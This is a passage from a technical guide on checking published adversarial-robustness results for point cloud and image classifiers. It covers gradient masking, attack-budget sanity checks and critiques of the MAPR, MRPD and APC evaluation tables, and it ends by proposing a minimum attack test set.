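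Such attacks can require a lot of computation and still fail. *Keep It Real* (2025) trained a separate network to imitate a diffusion purifier and used its gradients in the backward pass. After about 2,000 GPU-hours, the attack did no more damage than random noise. A later attack on a diffusion purifier succeeded using two GPUs for two days. Random noise of the same size is a useful baseline because an attack that can't beat it has found no usable gradient.

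PointDP should take less computation to attack than most image purifiers because it reverses only ten noising steps. If reversing each step takes one pass through the denoising network, an attack on 128 clouds with 200 attack steps and 20 noise draws per attack step needs about 5.1 million forward passes and as many backward passes. None of the published point cloud tests described above reports exact gradients of this kind, including the two that attacked PointDP with an estimated gradient.

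Running any attack of this type with a much larger budget is a quick way to check whether it works. On objects spanning -1 to 1, a budget of ε = 1 lets the attacker move every point to the origin. The defended model then receives the same input for every object, so its average accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common category. An attack that leaves accuracy well above that level at ε = 1 is failing, and its result at ε = 0.05 is weak evidence about the defence.

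## Checking a published robustness table

A reader can find many of the faults described so far from a published table and its settings alone. Most of the checks below come from the guide by Carlini and colleagues, who included each item because it would have exposed several flawed evaluations they knew of. They also warn against following the list mechanically, because evaluations of some of the strongest defences don't satisfy every item.

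### Start with the undefended model

A working attack should remove most of an undefended model's accuracy, so the undefended model's results serve as a control. *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* proposes a defence called MRPD and reports that direct PGD lowers the accuracy of an undefended PointNet++ only from 92.06% to 89.79%. Alonso and colleagues used PGD to lower the same architecture's accuracy to 11.55%. The budgets may differ, but PGD lowered the undefended model's accuracy by only 2.3 points in the MRPD paper, so MRPD's 89.14% under PGD is almost no evidence that the defence works.

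The results in *APC* have a similar problem. Under the Add and Perturb attacks, an ordinary PointNet's accuracy drops to 0.0%, but an ordinary PointNet++ keeps 84.4% and 80.9%, compared with 89.1% on unmodified objects. PointNet++ samples its centres from the point cloud, and if the sampling is random, a new sample may undo an attack that stopped just past the decision boundary.

A high score on an undefended model can also be correct if the budget is tiny, so the reader needs the norm, ε, the step size, the number of steps and restarts, the loss, and whether the attack computed gradients through the whole defence.

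### The checks in order

In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) ran several attacks on CIFAR-10 image classifiers, some of which mask their gradients. The table shows accuracy at ε = 8/255 for five of these classifiers. Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation are published defences. The last column gives a measure of gradient masking, which is explained below.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack | PGD, no limit on ε | FGSM–PGD similarity |
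|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 |
| Trained on PGD inputs | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% | 0.72 |
| Trained on FGSM inputs | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% | 0.0% | 0.48 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% | 4.0% | 0.45 |

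The accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 test images, so differences of a few points mean little.

**An iterative attack should find at least as many errors as a one-step attack such as FGSM**, because it can correct its direction after each step. If it finds fewer, the usual causes are a bug or badly chosen steps. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at every step for a single input, and trying a smaller step size if the attack doesn't make steady progress.

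Gomes treats a large gap between FGSM and stronger attacks as a sign of masking. The model trained on FGSM inputs fits this reading, because FGSM *raises* its accuracy from 71.0% to 77.0% while PGD lowers it to 0.0%. But the undefended ResNet-18 also has a gap of 43 points, even though PGD can use its gradients to cause an error on every image. A large gap therefore shows that the FGSM score is useless as a measure of robustness, but not that the PGD score is wrong.

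**Accuracy should level off as steps and restarts increase.** Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack finds more errors. If it does, the original attack used too few steps, which is a common fault and not evidence of masking. With a randomised model, extra restarts also produce more of the false successes described earlier.

A flat attack-success curve can also be misleading. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, attacked digit classifiers trained with differential privacy, which clips the training gradients and adds noise to protect individual training examples. PGD generally reached 100% success as the number of steps grew, but for one architecture with strong noise and a high clipping limit, its success levelled off below 100% after about ten steps. An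 earlier study had interpreted such a plateau as robustness, but Boenisch and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness to gradient masking.

**A very large ε should bring accuracy to near zero.** This is the large-budget test suggested earlier for purifiers, and it is stricter at ε = 2 because the attacker can turn any cloud into any other. Accuracy should also never rise as ε grows. The most likely cause of a false alarm is a step size that doesn't grow with the budget, since twenty steps of 0.005 can move a coordinate by at most 0.1, whatever ε is.

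Adversarial Interpolation fails this check, with 4.0% accuracy left under an unlimited attack. Feature Scatter passes with 0.0%, but PGD overstates its accuracy at the normal budget by 28.5 points compared with AutoAttack. As evidence against masking, *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) notes that its defense loses accuracy with increasing ε much as Feature Scatter does. Given Feature Scatter's AutoAttack result, this similarity does not rule out masking.

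*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds (2022)* adds a related check, a plot of the loss under FGSM against ε. A straight line suggests that the gradient describes the loss well over the whole distance. A model with masked gradients could still pass, as the three-point example of a neighbour switch shows. In that example, following the gradient moved the point left and the output rose in a straight line to the edge of the budget, but the errors lay to the right of the switch.

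**Transfer and query attacks should not beat direct gradient attacks.** If one does, the direct attack has missed something. Carlini and colleagues advise looking at the inputs on which only the black-box attack succeeded, to see whether they have anything in common. Before attributing the gap to the gradients, the reader should check whether the black-box attack had a larger budget, more steps or momentum that the direct attack lacked. A "transfer" attack may also have taken some of its gradients from the target model.

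Passing this check means little if the query attack was weak. Feature Scatter's accuracy was 67.0% under SPSA and 67.5% under PGD, a difference of one image in 200, but 39.0% under AutoAttack. Gomes ran SPSA for 15 steps with 256 samples per step, which is 3,840 evaluations if each sample is one evaluation, or 7,680 if it is a pair. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) makes a somewhat stronger comparison. AutoAttack, which includes the query attack Square, left the paper's defence with about the same accuracy as the gradient attack GAMA did, so Square probably added few errors. This is still evidence only about what Square can find in its 5,000 queries.

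**The worst case should be taken for each input.** An object should count as robust only if it survives every attack allowed by the threat model:

robust accuracy = average over objects of [ minimum over attacks of (1 if classified correctly, 0 if not) ]

Per-example worst-case accuracy counts a point cloud as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. It can be lower than accuracy under the most damaging single attack, although Carlini and colleagues note that the two figures are often close in practice.

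### Measures of masking

Gomes looked for a way to detect masking that takes less work than designing a new attack for every defence. Two of the five measures Gomes tested worked best. One is the cosine similarity between the FGSM perturbation and the ten-step PGD perturbation. The other, called PGD collinearity, is the average similarity between the perturbations from consecutive PGD iterations. Low values mean that the first gradient poorly predicted the final perturbation and that the attack kept changing direction.

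For the published defences without signs of masking, the FGSM–PGD similarity was between 0.65 and 0.77, compared with 0.48 for Feature Scatter and 0.45 for Adversarial Interpolation. The measure therefore detected the case that SPSA did not. But the undefended ResNet-18 scored 0.06, lower than either, so a low value can result from masking or from an ordinary lack of robustness. Gomes also found that the values depend on the architecture, so a tester first needs a reference value from a robust model of the same design.

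Neither measure transfers directly to point clouds. In PointNet, FGSM moves only the points that supply a maximum, roughly 580 of 1,024 in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. If PGD moves every point by the full ε, and moves each coordinate that FGSM moved in the same direction as FGSM did, the similarity is only √(580/1024), or 0.75. kNN layers can cause the opposite error. In the three-point example, FGSM and PGD both move the point left, so their similarity is 1 even though both miss the errors on the right.

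Comparing the gradient with measured changes in the loss would suit kNN models better. The tester draws 1,000 random arrays of ±1, measures the slope along each with probes at ±0.01, and correlates the results with the slopes that the gradient predicts. This takes 2,000 evaluations and one gradient. On a smooth loss the two sets of slopes agree closely, whereas in the three-point example the gradient predicts −1 and the probes measure +3.5. Max pooling also causes some disagreement, so an ordinary PointNet should provide the reference value. (Gomes's "linearization error", which measures how badly a linear approximation predicts the model's score after a perturbation, is based on a similar idea.)

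### The MAPR table

Alonso and colleagues propose Manifold-Aligned Point Recognition (MAPR), a way to make classifiers more robust without training on adversarial inputs. It supplements each point's three coordinates with 17 numbers that describe the local curvature and how the neighbourhood looks at four scales. During training, it also penalises the model for changing its prediction when the cloud is slightly rotated and jittered.

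The ModelNet40 results cover eight attacks on five architectures, with ordinary training, adversarial training and MAPR. The table compares direct PGD under an ℓ∞ limit with T-PGD, the momentum-based transfer attack mentioned earlier. None of these models removes outliers first.

| Accuracy | Ordinary, PGD | Ordinary, T-PGD | MAPR, PGD | MAPR, T-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 11.35% | 2.35% | 32.82% | 23.10% |
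| PointNet++ | 11.55% | 9.28% | 61.79% | 47.53% |
| DGCNN | 7.50% | 39.22% | 50.20% | 47.16% |
| CurveNet | 63.90% | 60.78% | 69.45% | 66.00% |
| PointMLP | 10.78% | 21.60% | 55.83% | 50.89% |

The table passes the first check because FGSM is weaker than BIM, and BIM is weaker than PGD, on every model. The ordinary DGCNN's accuracy drops from 80.88% under FGSM to 7.50% under PGD, but this alone does not indicate masking. Its 23.18% accuracy under BIM is more worrying. If BIM and PGD used the same steps, PGD's random start alone lowered accuracy by 15.7 points, and more restarts would probably lower it further. If they used different steps, at least one of the two attacks was poorly configured.

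The paper doesn't state the ε, the number of BIM steps or the surrogates for T-PGD in its main text or appendix. It also reports no runs with more steps, more restarts or larger budgets, so a reader can't apply the second and third checks.

The fourth check does find a possible problem, because T-PGD beats direct PGD on all five MAPR models, by 3 to 14 points. On PointNet++, if the budgets were equal, PGD failed to find adversarial inputs that exist for at least 14.3% of the test objects. But T-PGD also beats PGD by 9 points on the ordinary PointNet, which has no defence and no kNN layers. Momentum or a larger budget could explain that gap, and either would affect the MAPR results as well.

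PointNet may also have been one of the surrogate models used to attack it. T-PGD reduces its accuracy to 2.35%, which is remarkably low for a transfer attack. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (ICCV 2023) built adversarial inputs on one PointNet and tested them on another trained with different settings. The strongest of its eleven attacks still left 31.40% accuracy, even though shifted points could move by up to 0.16 per coordinate.

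The accuracy gained by replacing ordinary training with MAPR is more informative than the final scores. On DGCNN, MAPR raises accuracy by 42.7 points under PGD but only 7.9 under T-PGD, as one would expect if it mainly made adversarial inputs harder for PGD to find. But on PointNet and CurveNet, the gains under the two attacks are almost equal. Averaged over the five architectures, accuracy rises by 33.0 points under PGD and 20.3 under T-PGD, so some of the improvement may well be real.

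MAPR's extra features are one possible source of masking. They depend on a graph that links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, so even a MAPR version of PointNet contains neighbour lists. The most distant neighbour has a weight of e⁻¹, or 0.37, before normalisation, and when another point replaces it, all of that weight moves to the new point at once. The paper doesn't state whether the attacks recomputed the features after each step, or whether the gradient passed through them. The obvious first test would be to rerun PGD with the features recomputed at each step and the gradient passed through them.

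The paper's second dataset, ScanObjectNN, helps in interpreting the ordinary CurveNet's 63.90% accuracy under PGD. There, the same attack leaves CurveNet at 14.64% and the other four ordinary models between 0.00% and 1.53%. CurveNet again does best, but its gradients clearly lead to many errors. Its lead could come from real robustness or from random sampling inside the model, which would disturb the gradient from step to step. In the benchmark, PGD inputs built on PointNet with ε = 0.16 lowered an ordinary CurveNet to 27.96%. If Alonso and colleagues used a similar budget, their direct attack failed badly, but if they used 0.05, the two results may be compatible.

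The adversarial training used for comparison may also have been weak. It limited perturbations to an ℓ2 norm of 0.05. If that limit applied to the whole cloud, an attack spread evenly over all 6,144 coordinates could move each by only 0.0006. This would explain why the adversarially trained PointNet has only 21.56% accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD, and it would make MAPR's advantage over adversarial training less impressive.

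### What the average hides

Alonso and colleagues summarise each model by its average accuracy over the eight attacks. The undefended CurveNet averages 66.21%, fifth of the 15 models without outlier removal and ahead of DGCNN with MAPR. But its accuracy falls to 0.41% when the attacker adds 100 points, the lowest worst-case result of the 15.

Weak attacks raise the average accuracy. An attack that removes the 100 most important of 2,048 points leaves the adversarially trained CurveNet at 90.88%, slightly above its 90.64% on unmodified objects, but the average gives this result the same weight as any other. For the undefended PointNet, excluding the two least effective attacks lowers the average from 37.90% to 22.55%.

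The lowest accuracy in the table is only an upper limit on accuracy against an attacker who can choose the attack for each object. For PointNet++ with MAPR, clean accuracy is 90.15%. PGD lowers it by 28.4 percentage points, and T-PGD lowers it by 42.6. Accuracy under both attacks combined is close to 47.5% if they succeed on mostly the same objects, and 19.2% if they succeed on entirely different ones.

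### Which attacks recent papers run

None of the papers on MAPR, MRPD and APC includes a query attack, though these are only three examples of recent work. The table shows the number of attacks in each paper, with the 2023 benchmark for comparison.

| | Attacks on the tested model | Transfer attacks | Query attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alonso and colleagues | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* | 8 | 8 | 0 |
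| *APC* | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* | 0 | 11 | 0 |

*APC* justifies its choice by calling the white-box setting "the upper bound of attack strength". That is true of the best possible white-box attack, but the eleven attacks used in the paper may be weaker. The method puts a small purifying network in front of the classifier, and the paper describes no attack that computes gradients through this network. Such an attack would probably take little compute, since the network has only 0.2 million weights and cleans a cloud in a single pass of 0.002 seconds.

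MRPD trains a small set of extra inputs, called prompts, using guidance from image, text and point cloud models. It has no separate cleaning step. The researchers ran each of their eight attacks directly, then again with adversarial inputs built on PointNet++. The transferred inputs did more damage in six of the eight cases. Four of these are below.

| Attack on MRPD, ModelNet40 | Direct | Transferred from PointNet++ |
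|---|---|---|
| AOF (changes the smooth, low-frequency part of the shape) | 54.86% | 36.22% |
| AdvPC | 39.99% | 26.42% |
| ADD-HD (adds points) | 68.31% | 54.62% |
| ADD-CD (adds points) | 81.36% | 73.10% |

The paper presents the transfer results as evidence that the defence generalises, but these results also show that the direct attacks were not the worst case. The reason may be masking, or the attacks may have made larger changes on PointNet++ than on MRPD. Comparing the distances would test the second explanation. MRPD's training also included PGD inputs, and Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with an attack used in training is likely to overstate robustness.

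The benchmark is more consistent in one respect, because it gives every point-shifting attack the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.16. Its designers consider white-box attacks unrealistic, since companies rarely publish the weights of security-critical models. Carlini and colleagues argue instead for assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, because a defender can't count on keeping an algorithm secret. Which assumption to use depends on whether the score is meant to measure robustness against a likely attacker or in the worst case. A query attack would be useful for both, and the benchmark's rules allow a limited number of queries, but none of its eleven attacks uses them.

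Testing only with transfer attacks also makes undefended models look robust. The eight undefended models in the benchmark keep an average accuracy of 67.06% under these attacks. PGD is the benchmark's most damaging attack, with an average success rate of 51.84%, but it was the least damaging of the eight attacks in the direct tests of MRPD.

### A minimum test set

The settings below assume 1,024 points, coordinates from −1 to 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. "Survivors" are objects that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier runs. The query budgets are a judgement based on the earlier estimates for 3,072 coordinates, not an established standard.

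| Run | Objects | Settings | Model evaluations per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Whole test set | 200 steps of 0.005, five random starts with the DLR loss and five with the CW loss | 2,000, each with a gradient |
| Longer PGD | 200 survivors | The same with 400 steps | 4,000, each with a gradient |
| Transfer | All survivors | PGD with momentum on an ordinary copy of the model, an adversarially trained copy, PointNet, and all three averaged | 4 |
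| Random shifts | 200 survivors | Half drawn from the whole budget, half from its corners | 10,000 |
| SPSA | The same 200 | 100 steps of 0.005 with 1,000 directions each, CW loss | 200,000 |
| Label-only attack | 50 of the 200 | Success counts only if no coordinate moved by more than 0.05 | 50,000 |
| Larger budgets | 200 random objects | PGD at ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2, with 200 steps of ε/10 | 1,000, each with a gradient |

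The tester should compute every gradient through the whole defence, using the repairs described earlier for steps that are random or have no useful derivative. For SPSA, the tester should choose the probe size on about 20 separate objects and record accuracy after 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 queries. The label-only attack is mainly for models whose scores are so extreme that they round to the same value.

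Two controls make failed attacks easier to interpret. The first is to run PGD on an ordinary version of the same model, where it should bring accuracy close to zero. The second is to run SPSA on 50 objects for which PGD has already fooled the model. These objects have adversarial versions within the budget, so if SPSA misses most of them, its failure on the objects that PGD couldn't attack successfully is weak evidence that the model is robust.

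Suppose that PGD leaves 50% accuracy and SPSA then fools 20 of the 200 sampled survivors. The 95% interval for the share of all survivors that SPSA would fool is about 7% to 15%, so accuracy under both attacks is roughly 43% to 47%. The tester should then examine those 20 clouds, improve the gradient attack and rerun it on the whole test set, because the SPSA run covered only a sample.

The published results should include the clean accuracy, the settings of every run, and one file listing which attacks succeeded on which objects. With that file, readers can compute the worst case for each object, leave out an attack that turns out to be faulty, or add a new one without rerunning the others. Carlini and colleagues also recommend releasing the code and the exact trained model tested.
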